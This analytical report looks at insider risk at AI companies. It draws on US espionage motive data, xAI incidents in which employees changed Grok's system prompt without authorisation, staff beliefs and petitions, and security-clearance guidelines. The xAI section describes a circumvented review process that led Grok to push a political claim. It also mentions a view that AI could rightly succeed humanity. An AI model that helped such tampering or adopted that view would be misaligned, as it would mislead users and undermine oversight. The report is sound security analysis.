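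The database includes only detected spies, and detection depends partly on luck and policy. During the Iraq War, American forces captured Iraqi intelligence records, which US prosecutors used to bring cases against about a dozen Iraqis living in the United States. Prosecutors have also used the foreign-agent charge much more since 2001, partly because it is easier to prove than espionage. Both could increase the number of known loyalists even if the actual number stayed the same.

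An earlier edition of the study shows how much the results depend on when researchers look. *Changes in Espionage by Americans* (Herbig, 2008) covered 173 people, of whom only 37 had begun spying since 1990. Its summary states that 57% of this recent group spied solely because of divided loyalties, but that was 8 of the 14 people who had a single motive. Divided loyalties were the main motive for 17 of the 37 (46%), against 16% of those who began before 1990. This 30-point gap had shrunk to 16 points by 2017. The recent group had grown by 30 people, but the number whose main motive was divided loyalties had risen by only seven.

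The figures for the earlier cohorts changed too, as researchers learned of more old cases. Between the two editions, the number of people who had begun spying before 1990 rose by six, and so did the number who had acted mainly from divided loyalties. The totals for money and disgruntlement stayed the same. The simplest explanation is that all six additions had acted mainly from divided loyalties, although coders may have revised some older entries.

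That would make sense if unpaid believers are harder to catch. Reports mention unexplained affluence for 44 of the 209 spies, and colleagues and investigators won't find that clue in someone who takes no money. The late discoveries raised the 1980s share from 13% to 18%, which narrowed the gap. But believers who began after 1990 have had less time to be discovered, so the recent share may also be too low.

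### Ana Montes and the Myerses

Three of the best-known ideologically motivated spies worked for Cuba for decades. Ana Montes was a Cuba analyst at the Defense Intelligence Agency. Walter Kendall Myers worked for the State Department, and his wife Gwendolyn, who had no access to secrets herself, helped him. According to Herbig, all three began spying in 1980. The FBI arrested Montes in 2001 and the Myerses in 2009.

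The Myerses took no money, and Montes is not known to have accepted any beyond expenses. At her sentencing, Montes called American policy towards Cuba cruel and unfair and said "I felt morally obligated to help the island defend itself". Myers told the court that he and his wife had wanted to help Cubans defend their revolution, and denied that they were anti-American.

Such statements need some caution, because offenders with quite different motives also say they were helping. Herbig describes some who said this after spying to please a lover, a father or a friend. Better evidence of motive is that Montes and the Myerses took serious risks for decades without a salary. Theodore Hall also spied without pay, though for a much shorter time.

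Spies who received no money were not necessarily motivated by ideology. About 68% of those who began after 1990 were unpaid, but of the 94 unpaid spies across all three cohorts, 46 were intercepted before they could pass anything on. Herbig identifies only 24 who acted from ideology or divided loyalties and didn't seek payment.

By starting date, Montes and the two Myerses belong to the 1980s, the decade when money was the most dominant motive. Their arrests in the 2000s may have made ideological spying look like a new problem.

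### A larger share, but of what?

A motive's share can grow because other motives have become less common. In the 1980s, 13 known spies started mainly because of divided loyalties, or 1.3 a year. Between 1990 and 2015, 24 did, or 0.9 a year. Over the same periods, the number who started mainly for money fell from 4.7 a year to about one.

The end of the Cold War probably explains much of that collapse, since the Soviet Union had been by far the biggest buyer of American secrets. In the 1980s, many young servicemen had also tried to sell secrets, often incompetently. Once they and their main buyer were gone, loyalists would have made up a larger share of the remaining cases even if their own behaviour hadn't changed.

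None of these figures is a rate. To learn whether people with foreign loyalties have become more dangerous, one would need to know how many such people have access to secrets and never give them away, and nobody has counted them. If the number of employees with close ties abroad doubled between two periods, one would expect the number of spies with such ties to double too, even if each employee were as trustworthy as before.

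In the data, divided loyalties were the main motive for about a fifth to a third of known American spies in each period. That share has probably grown since 1990. It is not known whether a typical employee with access is now more likely to spy out of conviction.

### Foreign ties among people born in the United States

Divided loyalties played some part for 25% of the spies in the database who began before 1990 and 45% of those who began later. Naturalised citizens, who have divided loyalties more often than other spies, grew from 19% to 34% of the total, which explains about a third of the rise. Before 1990, divided loyalties played some part for 16% of native-born spies and 63% of naturalised ones. If those rates had stayed the same, the larger share of naturalised spies would have raised the overall figure to only 32%.

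Much of the remaining rise was among native-born spies, for whom the figure almost doubled, to 30%. Nineteen of the 44 native-born spies in the recent cohort had foreign business or professional connections, compared with 12 of 115 before 1990, and 14 had foreign cultural ties, compared with seven. However, the number with foreign relatives fell from 21 in the earliest cohort to nine in the latest. Herbig likewise warns against attributing the rise in divided loyalties only to naturalised citizens.

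All these percentages describe people who had already spied, so they can't show how risky foreign ties are.

### Data and cases since 2015

Newer datasets are larger or cover other countries, but contain less information about motive. The Cato Institute, a US think tank, identified 1,485 people who spied on American soil between 1990 and 2019, for governments or for commercial gain. Of these, 890 (60%) were born abroad. This share can't be compared directly with Herbig's figures, because Herbig counts only US citizens.

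*Espionage by Europeans* (Jonsson, 2024) analyses convictions from 2010 to 2021 along the lines of the large American studies. The Swedish Defence Research Agency's *Threat of spies is increasing in Europe* (2022) describes a study of 62 people involved in known cases from the same years, 42 of whom had been convicted. A newer study from the agency covers 70 convicted spies, 47 of them linked to Russia, according to Science Norway's *How spies are recruited in Europe*. Nordic Defence Sector's *Espionage in Europe becomes more complex* reports that the cases come from 20 countries and that the researchers suspect many more have gone unreported.

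According to a summary by Breached.company, spies in eastern Europe are motivated by historical and cultural ties to Russia, while those in western Europe more often want money or are personally dissatisfied. This is plausible, since many people in the Baltic states have Russian roots, but the summary is second-hand and gives no figures. If it is right, any European average would depend heavily on which countries prosecute the most spies.

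Even a detailed judgment may not establish a spy's motive. In January 2023 a Stockholm court convicted two men of spying for Russian military intelligence over ten years and sentenced one to life in prison, according to the Swedish Security Service's *Life imprisonment for gross espionage* (2023). The court found that the purpose was to benefit Russia. As in Ding's case, a person can have that kind of purpose because of money, loyalty or pressure.

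Leaks have also become more prominent. According to a CIA essay on the psychology of leaking, an earlier article from 2003 left the subject out because leaks weren't a leading threat then. But more leaks don't necessarily mean that more people are acting out of ideology. Jack Teixeira, an Air National Guardsman who shared classified documents on Discord in 2022 and 2023, seems mainly to have wanted to impress his friends there.

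Victor Manuel Rocha, a former US ambassador to Bolivia who pleaded guilty in 2024 to acting secretly for Cuba, appears to have been motivated by ideology. He had called the United States the enemy in conversations with an undercover FBI agent. According to prosecutors, he began in 1973, so counting him would add a case to Herbig's earliest cohort and slightly reduce the apparent rise since 1990.

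## Are AI companies more exposed? xAI's staff disputes and the evidence on strong beliefs

There is no public database of AI insiders like the one on American spies, so people who think AI companies are unusually exposed rely mostly on incidents and staff beliefs. Several of the incidents happened at xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, in 2025. Twice, somebody changed the instructions for its chatbot, Grok, without permission. Other employees lost or left their jobs over things they had written or said.

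### Two changes to Grok's instructions

A system prompt is a set of written instructions that a company adds to a chatbot's conversations. Anyone who can edit it can change what the chatbot tells a very large number of people at once, without altering the model's weights.

In February 2025, users noticed an instruction in Grok's prompt to ignore all sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. They could see it because xAI let users view its prompts. Reason (2025) describes an answer in which Grok's visible reasoning revealed the instruction, but Grok still called Musk a "notable contender" for the biggest source of disinformation on X.

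Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI and its head of engineering, said in posts on X that an employee had added the line without asking anyone for confirmation, thinking it would help (Fortune, 2025). According to eWeek, he also said that the employee had seen negative posts on X, that code reviewers had missed the change and that Musk wasn't involved. xAI removed the line after users pointed it out.

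Babuschkin also said that the employee had come from OpenAI and hadn't "fully absorbed xAI's culture yet". This is odd, because the line protected xAI's owner, which looks more like too much loyalty than too little. If the rest of his account is right, the employee was trying to protect the company's reputation, which is neither sabotage nor obviously ideological. But Babuschkin had good reason to keep the blame away from Musk.

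The change in May was more serious. At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May, someone altered the prompt of the version of Grok that replies to posts on X. Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in answers to unrelated questions. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* cites a question about a baseball player's salary, and SpaceDaily cites one about how often HBO had changed its name. The replies stopped within a few hours.

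More than a day later, xAI confirmed that an "unauthorized modification" had directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. The company said its review process for prompt changes "was circumvented", according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025), and promised checks to stop employees from changing the prompt without review. It also began publishing Grok's prompts on GitHub, IT-Online reports. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* notes that xAI didn't say what had happened to the people responsible.

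This change is the better candidate for an ideological act, since somebody bypassed a safeguard to push a political claim. But Musk had publicly made much the same claim about South Africa. The person may have shared his view, wanted to please him, or wanted to embarrass him by having Grok repeat it absurdly. The change would clearly be sabotage only in the last case, and xAI has published nothing that would show which motive the person had.

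### Disputes over opinions

In July 2025 Michael Druggan, an engineer at xAI, said on X that he had lost his job because of posts about his "stance on AI philosophy". Tech Issues Today links this to his support for the "worthy successor" movement, whose members think an advanced enough AI could deserve to take over from humanity. Druggan wrote that nobody in the movement was anti-human, and that things other than humans can matter morally.

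This is his own account of why he left. It concerns his opinions, and he doesn't describe any accusation that he took files or interfered with a model. An employer might reasonably wonder whether someone with this view would care about keeping AI under human control, but a philosophical position about the distant future is weak evidence of how a person will use their access to company systems.

Two other disputes at xAI were about speech. In February 2025 an engineer named De Kraker said the company had told him to delete a post or be fired, because the post mentioned its forthcoming model, Grok 3. In a statement quoted by Windows Central, he said xAI had already acknowledged the model publicly. He refused and left. In June 2026 another engineer, Devin Kim, sued the company. Bloomberg Government's *Former xAI Staffer Says He Was Fired for Questioning Grok Safety* (2026) reports his claim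 that xAI dismissed him in September 2025, shortly before he was due to present safety concerns to its leaders. Both accounts give only the former employee's side of the dispute.

Two of the five episodes were breaches whose motives are unclear, and the other three were disputes in which nobody is known to have misused access. A list of "ideological incidents at xAI" could easily mix the two kinds.

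### Why belief might raise the risk

Few other businesses recruit people for a cause as much as AI companies do. Anthropic's charter requires it to weigh its shareholders' interests against a public purpose, which its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) gives as the responsible development of advanced AI "for the long-term benefit of humanity". The company also warns potential investors that its product poses existential risks, as Fried (2026) reports in *Inside Anthropic's massive — and wild — IPO prospectus*. A company that describes itself like this will attract people who believe it. The three researchers whom OpenAI dismissed in 2026 wrote that its mission had been "central to our lives". Someone that committed may feel they owe more to the mission than to their employer, which matters if they come to think the employer no longer serves it.

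Staff also expect much more from AI than the public does. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026), a study for Anthropic, found that 91% of the company's staff who responded, but only 39% of US adults, expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. Over half of the staff thought that by then AI could do at least 80% of their current work, compared with 5% of US workers. A summary on a Korean developers' forum, *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), gives the samples as 1,334 staff and 10,980 adults, surveyed in August 2026.

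These differences are large, but the questions were about progress, not extinction or breaking rules. The staff also reasoned much like the public. In both groups, people who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment, and the link was about equally strong. Anthropic's employees seem to differ from the public mainly in how fast they think AI is improving, which they are in a good position to observe.

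Figures on fear of AI are older or less representative. In a 2022 survey of machine learning researchers by the research group AI Impacts, the typical respondent gave a 5% chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly severe, and 10% when the question specified losing control of AI. Fortune (2026) notes that Evan Hubinger of Anthropic cited a similar number when he supported Jacob Coxon's warning. Most of those surveyed presumably didn't work at a leading AI company, and Hubinger is one person who chose to speak.

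A person who believes there is a one-in-ten chance of catastrophe may think that lowering that chance is worth losing a career or going to prison. Unlike most employees of a bank or a car manufacturer, an AI employee can come to believe, rightly or wrongly, that stealing a file would save the world.

The field is also small and its members know each other. Before joining OpenAI, Tomek Korbak had worked at Anthropic, and Mikita Balesni had helped found Apollo Research, which studies misaligned AI. According to Korbak and colleagues, the three dismissed researchers had started a position paper across several organisations before any of them took their latest jobs. When former colleagues work for rivals and evaluators, secrets can easily pass between them, and friends may encourage each other's views. But these three specialised in working with outsiders, so they probably had more such ties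 than a typical employee.

### What the petition can and can't measure

The best count of concerned staff comes from "Pacing the Frontier", the employee petition of July 2026. It asked the US government to help build the tools needed to slow AI development if that became necessary, according to Fortune (2026). A copy made on 28 July (akrolsmir, 2026, *Pacing the Frontier*) has 1,134 signatories, including 533 from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. By October, Korbak and colleagues put the number from OpenAI at 394.

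Fortune (2026), citing the *Financial Times*, reported that OpenAI had about 4,500 employees in March 2026 and planned to have about 8,000 by the end of the year. The 394 who signed the petition were therefore between 5% and 9% of its staff. The share who favoured it was at least that large, since some who agreed will not have signed.

An employee could sign the petition and be entirely in line with management, so it would be a mistake to treat the signatories as dissidents. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, both signed it. Sam Altman said that OpenAI had helped shape the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), and Anthropic endorsed the petition as a company, as thezvi recorded.

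Even so, 267 people on the July list, nearly a quarter, signed anonymously. They may have disliked publicity, or worried about a future employer, a visa or their own manager. If some were afraid to openly sign a request their chief executive supported, they would probably be more afraid to raise something he opposed.

### Why belief might lower it

The petition also supports the opposite argument, that committed staff are less likely to betray an AI company. Staff who fear AI have less reason to act in secret if their bosses share the fear. In September 2026 Pachocki himself warned that the world was unprepared for a rapid rise in AI and said he expected developers to slow down voluntarily, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

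Staff have other lawful outlets too, and Kim went to court. Earlier in the year, hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees signed an open letter urging their companies to refuse the Pentagon's demands to use AI for domestic mass surveillance and for killing without human oversight (Engadget, *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic*). These routes don't always work, and Anthropic's staff have little formal power over the company because the shares it plans to issue to them carry votes only on limited matters. But a person who can complain in public under their own name has less need to protest by stealing something.

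Unhappy staff at AI companies can also leave. xAI lost two co-founders and at least six other researchers within a few weeks in early 2026, as Nolan (2026) reports in *X-odus*, and by then half of its founding team had gone. Skilled AI researchers can usually find another job quickly, often at a company whose policy they prefer. Many unhappy believers should therefore leave before they do anything worse, though people about to leave also have a last chance to copy files.

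The known thefts also seem to have had mainly commercial motives. Linwei Ding, the only AI engineer in this report convicted of theft by a jury, was mainly trying to build a company. Outsiders' attempts to copy models seem commercial as well. Anthropic told investors that 5% to 7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came from customers who broke its policies or terms. According to Fried, some experts believe much of this revenue came from distillation, which means training another model on the answers.

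This record probably exaggerates the share of commercial thieves because believers, as with spies, may be harder to catch. Ding left evidence when he pitched his company to investors, but an idealist who secretly keeps a copy of a model or damages a training run would leave much less.

### Research on committed workforces

Research on other workplaces suggests that commitment can make people both more loyal and more troublesome. For *The Call of the Wild* (2009), Stuart Bunderson and Jeffery Thompson interviewed American zookeepers and then surveyed nearly a thousand of them. Keepers who saw their work as a calling were more willing to give up pay and comfort for it. They also held their zoo to a higher standard and watched more closely for signs that managers were neglecting the animals.

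Safety researchers at AI companies seem quite similar to the zoo workers in the study. They might tolerate long hours and a lot of frustration, and then react strongly to a decision that another employee would consider ordinary business. But complaining about how a zoo treats its animals is not theft, which the study didn't measure.

People can also break rules for an employer's benefit. In *Unethical Behavior in the Name of the Company* (2010), Elizabeth Umphress, John Bingham and Marie Mitchell found that employees who identified strongly with their organisation were more willing to act unethically to help it, but only if they also believed strongly in returning favours. The February change to Grok, as Babuschkin described it, would be a mild example. An employer who looks only for disaffected staff would miss this kind of offender.

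A strong culture, in which staff share a view of how to do things, may be less useful in an industry that changes as fast as AI. In a 2002 study of large American companies, Jesper Sørensen found that those with strong cultures performed more consistently, but this advantage disappeared in volatile industries. He measured financial performance, however, so applying the result to security is a guess.

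All three studies are about ordinary workplaces, where nobody could copy a dangerous technology. They make both arguments about AI companies more plausible but don't show which effect is larger.

### What a real comparison would need

To find out whether AI companies are more exposed, one would calculate the same rate for AI and for another sector:

rate = offences with a given motive ÷ employee-years

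An employee-year is one person employed for one year. Both sectors would have to define offences and motives in the same way and have similar chances of detecting offences. The count should also include only people with comparable access. AI companies publish almost none of this information.

It is still possible to work out how much reassurance the absence of known cases provides. Suppose each employee-year carries an independent chance p of a known offence. The chance of seeing no offences in n employee-years is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

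(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n

OpenAI, for example, had more than 3,000 employees in November 2025, according to Palazzolo and Muppidi, and about 4,500 the following March. If it averaged roughly 4,500 over the year to December 2026, that makes 4,500 employee-years. There is no publicly confirmed case from that year of an OpenAI employee committing theft or sabotage out of conviction, so the upper bound on the rate is 3/4,500, or one employee in 1,500 per year. That is not very reassuring, because it would still allow three offenders a year in a company of that size.

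Adding Anthropic lowers the bound only a little. Contrary Research puts the company's headcount at 1,097 in 2025. Counting those employees for one year, and assuming no cases there either, lowers the bound to about one in 1,900.

Undetected offences weaken it much more. If only a fraction d of offences becomes public, the bound on the true rate is 3/(d × n). The denominator also shrinks if most employees couldn't have committed the offence. The 10% figures in this table are only illustrations, because nobody outside the companies knows the real ones.

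| Assumption about OpenAI's 4,500 employee-years | 95% upper bound per year |
|---|---|
| Every offence becomes public and every employee had the means | 1 in 1,500 employees |
| One offence in ten becomes public | 1 in 150 employees |
| Every offence becomes public, but only 10% of employees had the means | 1 in 150 of those employees |
| One offence in ten becomes public and only 10% had the means | 1 in 15 of those employees |

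Some cases may also not have been discovered yet, since Ana Montes spied for more than 15 years before her arrest and most of these employee-years are less than a year old. If a court convicted Abdulrahman Alfozan and found that he had acted out of loyalty to Saudi Arabia, the count would rise from zero to one, and the upper bound would rise from 3/n to about 4.7/n, or one in 950.

For comparison, 24 Americans are known to have begun spying between 1990 and 2015 mainly because of divided loyalties. About 4.2 million people were cleared to see US government secrets at the end of that period. Assuming an average of 3 million over the 26 years, which is a guess, the rate was 24/(26 × 3,000,000), or about three per ten million people per year. Excluding the spies who had no clearance would lower it further. The comparison is rough because espionage is a narrower offence than theft or sabotage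 for any cause.

The simplest upper bound for OpenAI is about 2,000 times this rate. The public record therefore cannot be used to tell whether the company's staff are far more dangerous than people with security clearances, or safer. Bringing the bound down to three per ten million would take about ten million employee-years without a case, or more than 2,000 years at a company of OpenAI's size.

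Thefts are too rare to be a useful basis for comparing sectors. AI companies could learn more by pooling confidential records of lesser breaches, such as unauthorised copying or bypassed reviews, and noting what access each person had and their apparent motive. If one employee in 200 committed such a breach each year, 4,500 employees would produce about 22 cases a year, enough for a first comparison with defence contractors or drug companies that kept similar records. But the motives behind lesser breaches may differ from those behind a theft of weights, and many of the people who commit them may simply think they are helping, like the employee in Babuschkin's account.

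## US security clearance rules on allegiance and foreign ties, applied to AI companies

AI companies have little data on which beliefs or ties make an employee dangerous. The US government has been deciding whom to trust with secrets for decades, and it has published its criteria for judging allegiance, foreign relatives and second passports. They appear in the Director of National Intelligence's *National Security Adjudicative Guidelines* (2017), issued as part of Security Executive Agent Directive 4 (SEAD 4). Federal agencies must apply these guidelines to anyone being considered for a sensitive post or a security clearance (permission to see classified information), including employees of private contractors.

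The 2017 text still appears to be in force. The law firm Compass Rose Legal Group presents it as the current standard in its guide *Adjudicative Guidelines (SEAD 4)*, which was online in July 2026.

### Thirteen guidelines and one judgement

The guidelines, lettered A to M, cover allegiance, foreign influence, foreign preference, sexual behaviour, personal conduct, finances, alcohol, drugs, psychological conditions, crime, handling protected information, outside activities and using information technology. Only the first three are mainly about countries. Each guideline explains a concern, then lists conditions that may disqualify an applicant and others that may mitigate the concern.

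Adjudicators, the officials who decide, weigh all of this together under what SEAD 4 calls the whole-person concept. They must consider both favourable and unfavourable information. For any troubling conduct, they ask how serious and recent it was, how old the person was at the time, why the person did it, whether someone could use it to pressure the person, and whether it is likely to happen again. They can also grant a clearance with a warning, or with measures to manage a particular risk.

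The process still favours refusal, because adjudicators must resolve any doubt in favour of national security and can reject someone over a single concern. Lying often hurts an applicant more than the fact it was meant to hide, because anyone who won't answer lawful questions truthfully will normally fail under Guideline E, on personal conduct.

SEAD 4 forbids discrimination by national origin but allows consideration of foreign ties. National origin and foreign ties overlap a good deal, since people who grew up abroad are more likely to have parents there.

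### Guideline A: allegiance

Guideline A states that there is "no positive test for allegiance", so adjudicators look for signs that it is missing. The most serious is taking part in, supporting, training for or advocating sabotage, espionage, treason, terrorism or sedition against the United States. Associating or sympathising with people who commit these acts, or with groups that use illegal means to overthrow or influence the government, can also disqualify an applicant.

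An applicant can answer the concern by showing that they didn't know about a group's unlawful aims and left when they learned of them, that their involvement was lawful humanitarian work, or that it was brief and came from curiosity or academic interest. Adjudicators may also disregard involvement that happened long ago or in very unusual circumstances.

Henderson (2019), a writer on clearances, points out that Guidelines B and C cover most of what people think of as allegiance. The 2017 revision added a clause to Guideline A about placing another country's interests above those of the United States, but he thinks the clause would fit better under Guideline C.

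Guideline A comes closest to policing belief where it refers to sympathy. A researcher who signs a petition calling the government reckless about AI meets none of its conditions. But if the researcher admires a protest group that illegally blocks the entrance to a federal building to demand AI regulation, that sympathy could raise a concern on a literal reading, because the group is using illegal means to influence the government. A sensible adjudicator would probably give it little weight, but an employer that copied the wording would have to rely on every manager to use the same judgment.

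Published decisions about allegiance are rare. One that reached a federal appeals court concerned Abdel Moniem El-Ganayni, an Egyptian-born American physicist at a laboratory that works on naval reactors. The Department of Energy revoked his clearance in 2008 after raising the possibility, under its own rules, that he had conflicting allegiances. El-Ganayni said the department was punishing him for criticising the FBI and American foreign policy. In 2010 the court upheld the dismissal of his lawsuit because judges may not review the merits of a clearance decision, so it did not decide whether he was right.

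### Guideline B: foreign influence

Foreign contacts and interests are a concern under Guideline B because they may divide a person's allegiance or give someone a way to manipulate or threaten that person. The second concern can apply even to someone who is completely loyal, so a loyal person could still fail under Guideline B.

Contact with a foreign relative, friend or colleague counts as a concern only if it creates a heightened risk of pressure or exploitation, and the same test applies to people who share the applicant's home. Other concerns include substantial property or business interests abroad, unauthorised contact with foreign intelligence, failure to report foreign ties when required, and a conflict between the duty to protect secrets and a wish to help a foreign person or country. The country matters too, especially if it is known to target Americans for sensitive information.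 Abdulrahman Alfozan's alleged contacts with the Saudi royal family would fall under these rules.

The most useful mitigating condition for an ordinary applicant is that a conflict of interest is unlikely, given the foreign country involved, who the relatives are and what jobs they hold. An applicant can also show that the foreign contact is casual and infrequent, or that their ties to the United States are so deep that they would resolve any conflict in its favour. Promptly reporting contacts and threats, as the agency's rules require, also helps.

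The Defense Department's Appeal Board, which hears cases about contractors' employees, has interpreted these ideas for decades. In a 2002 decision it warned against relying too much on a country's friendliness, because friendly countries have also spied on the United States, particularly for economic and technical secrets. In 2006 it considered how much an applicant's good security record should count against family ties abroad. The Board usually gave such a record very little weight, but it recognised an exception for people who had followed the rules in dangerous conditions while making a significant contribution to national security. This exception helps an interpreter who served with American troops, but an AI researcher with a clean ten-year record in an office would rarely qualify for it.

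### Guideline C: foreign preference

Guideline C covers behaviour that suggests a preference for another country. The disqualifying conditions include hiding a foreign passport from security officials, using one to enter or leave the United States, taking a job in a foreign government or army, and declaring an intention to give up US citizenship.

Dual citizenship isn't disqualifying by itself. Adjudicators need objective evidence that it conflicts with US interests or that the person tried to conceal it. Under the previous guidelines, using the rights of a foreign citizenship, even by keeping a current foreign passport, could disqualify an American. ClearanceJobs (2017) reported that this change to Guideline C was the only major revision after eight years of review.

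The guideline isn't entirely consistent about applying for another citizenship. It lists an application as a condition that could raise a concern, but its introduction treats one as harmless without evidence of conflict or concealment. Presumably the application gives adjudicators a reason to ask questions, and they decide based on the answers.

Mitigating conditions cover citizenship that comes only from birth or parentage, the use of foreign citizenship rights before becoming a US citizen, and a willingness to renounce a citizenship that conflicts with US interests. The emphasis on behaviour predates the 2017 text, since the Appeal Board held in 1999 that the issue was whether applicants' actions showed a preference for another country, not whether they had two nationalities.

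The table sorts the main disqualifying conditions by what triggers them.

| Guideline | Acts | Relationships | Sympathies |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: allegiance | Taking part in, supporting or advocating sabotage, espionage, treason, terrorism or sedition | Association with people who do these things | Sympathy with such people, or with groups that use illegal means to influence the government |
| B: foreign influence | Failing to report foreign ties; risky conduct abroad | Relatives, friends, housemates and business interests that create a heightened risk | A wish to help a foreign person or country that conflicts with the duty to protect secrets |
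| C: foreign preference | Hiding a foreign passport; working for a foreign government; renouncing US citizenship | None that is enough by itself | None listed separately; adjudicators infer a preference from acts |

The Office of the Director of National Intelligence has publicly released a review of research relevant to these rules (ODNI, 2016). The review groups Guideline A with other "national conflict" guidelines and explains them with the theory of planned behaviour. In this psychological model, people's intentions depend on their attitude to an act, what they think others expect and how much control they believe they have. If the theory is right, the attitude that matters most is the one towards giving away secrets, which is distinct from affection for a country, though such affection might influence it.

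### An invented applicant

Mara, a fictional AI researcher, grew up abroad. She became a US citizen at 31 and kept her first citizenship. Her parents, both retired teachers, still live in her home town, and she calls them every week. Her home country's government paid for her doctorate on condition that she return and work there for three years. She chose to stay in the United States and repaid the money.

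This history raises no concern under Guideline A. Accepting a scholarship isn't an act against the United States, and Mara has no connection with anyone who has committed one.

Guideline C, which covers foreign preference, should also be manageable. Her second citizenship comes from birth, she took the scholarship before she became an American, and she has reported her foreign passport and travels on her US one. Her refusal to go back and work for the foreign government suggests that she prefers the US, though she may just have liked her job.

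Her contact with her parents is the difficult part because it isn't casual or infrequent. Under Guideline B, she would have to rely on who they are, where they live and how settled she is in the United States. An adjudicator would also ask whether she still hears from the scholarship office. If the country is a close ally with no history of pressuring emigrants, she would probably get her clearance.

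Now suppose her home country often recruits emigrants to obtain American technology. Mara's conduct is the same, but her parents are now a serious concern because officials there could threaten their pensions or their freedom. She might well be refused a clearance, and refusal would be more likely if her father worked for the interior ministry.

Suppose instead that the country is friendly but Mara left the scholarship off her form. The omission itself is now a problem under Guideline E and perhaps Guideline B. She could reduce it by correcting the form before investigators confronted her. If a former scholarship official had asked her over dinner about her employer's unreleased models, promptly reporting the conversation would count in her favour.

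Mara can control what she discloses and reports, but not where her parents live. A government may decide that it has to refuse some loyal people because others could pressure them. An employer that does the same should at least not call the refusal a judgement about loyalty.

### What a private employer can borrow

Some features of SEAD 4 would suit an AI company. The company could publish the kinds of conduct that cause concern and the facts that mitigate them, so that employees know what to disclose and managers can't invent new grounds for concern. It could treat an employee's prompt report of a foreign approach as evidence of reliability. It could also consider the particular foreign relationship, as Guideline B requires, instead of the employee's citizenship.

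Other features of the clearance system depend on a government running it. Normally only US citizens can get a clearance, but AI companies rely heavily on people from other countries. The think tank MacroPolo studied leading AI researchers in 2022 and found that 38% of those working at American institutions had earned their first degree in China and 37% in the United States. A first degree is only a rough guide to nationality, but a company that copied the citizenship rule would lose a large part of its research staff.

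Government investigators can also consult criminal and intelligence records, and lying to them can be a federal crime. A company can order a commercial background check and call an applicant's references, but it has no reliable way to find out whether the applicant's cousin abroad works for an intelligence service. It may be tempted to use nationality as a substitute.

Contractor employees who are refused clearance also have some protection. Under the Department of Defense's *Defense Industrial Personnel Security Clearance Review Program* (1992), they can get written reasons, a hearing before an administrative judge and an appeal. These rights have limits, as El-Ganayni discovered, but most private employees in the United States have no right to any hearing before they lose their jobs. A company that was as suspicious as the government but didn't adopt its procedures would make less informed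 decisions and give people fewer ways to correct them.

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act forbids most employers from discriminating by national origin, and immigration law forbids many kinds of discrimination by citizenship. Exceptions apply where the government requires a clearance or citizenship for the work. A company that decided on its own to reject everyone born in China would probably be breaking the law.

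Under US export controls, showing certain technology to a foreign national inside the United States counts as exporting it, so a company may need a licence before some employees can work with it. But the Justice Department has warned employers not to treat these controls as permission to hire only citizens.

### Does nationality predict spying?

The Cato Institute's count of 890 foreign-born spies and 595 others, nearly all of them born in the United States, can be turned into a rough rate. Over the 30 years to 2019 the country had on average about 34 million foreign-born residents and 258 million native-born ones, so the yearly rates were

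890/(30 × 34 million) = 0.9 per million foreign-born residents

595/(30 × 258 million) = 0.08 per million native-born residents

The foreign-born rate is about eleven times higher. That difference is worth taking seriously, but it is not a fair way to compare two colleagues at an AI company. Immigrants are much more likely than other residents to work in science and engineering, where there are secrets worth stealing. Some of the spies came to the United States in order to spy, and investigators may have looked harder at foreigners. A fair comparison would use people with the same access, and no one has published those numbers. Herbig's data on American spies don't allow that comparison either.

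Even without correction, the foreign-born rate is below one in a million per year. Nationality may therefore shift the odds but still be nearly useless for identifying a spy, because false positives would far outnumber spies, as the next section explains.

The Justice Department tried something close to a focus on nationality with its China Initiative, which ran from November 2018 to February 2022 and was meant to counter economic espionage and other threats from China. In December 2021, *MIT Technology Review* counted 77 cases with about 150 defendants. Nearly 90% of the defendants were of Chinese heritage, and about a quarter had been convicted. Only 19 cases involved a charge under the Economic Espionage Act. Many others accused academics of failing to disclose links with China, and several of these failed, including the case against Gang Chen, a professor at MIT.

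The share of convictions was low partly because some defendants were abroad and out of reach, so it doesn't mean three-quarters were innocent. The initiative caught some real thieves, but it also seems to have frightened many people who had done nothing wrong. In a survey of about 1,300 scientists of Chinese descent at American universities, published by Yu Xie and colleagues in 2023, some 72% didn't feel safe as researchers and 61% had thought about leaving the country. People with strong feelings may have been more likely to answer, and far fewer will have left than thought about it.

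Qian Xuesen came to the United States from China in 1935, helped found the Jet Propulsion Laboratory in California and worked on American military rockets during the Second World War. In 1949 he applied for US citizenship. The following year the government withdrew his clearance, alleging that he had belonged to the Communist Party in the 1930s, which he denied. When he tried to go to China, officials detained him, then kept him in the United States for five years, partly so that his knowledge would go out of date. Dan Kimball, a former Navy secretary, called his treatment "the stupidest thing this country ever did". The government let him leave in 1955, during negotiations over Americans held in China, and he went on to lead the Chinese missile programme.

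Qian was an exceptional engineer, so it is hard to generalise from his case, and he might have gone back eventually anyway. But his application for citizenship suggests that he had meant to stay. His case is especially relevant to algorithmic insights, which people carry in their heads. A company can cut off a researcher's access to model weights, but if it drives the researcher to a foreign competitor, it may cause the transfer of knowledge it feared.

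### Proposals for vetting AI staff

The two highest levels of the RAND scale for protecting algorithmic insights include vetting to government standards. Gekker and colleagues put vetting for sensitive AI work in the same group of priorities as sharing classified threat intelligence with companies, which makes vetting a joint task for government and industry. This is sensible, since the government holds records that companies can't search.

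Leopold Aschenbrenner, whom OpenAI had dismissed a few months earlier, went further in his essay *Situational Awareness* (2024). He expected the most advanced AI research to move into a government project, and called for extreme vetting and security clearances for its staff. Such a project could check its staff thoroughly, but ordinary clearance rules would exclude most foreign researchers.

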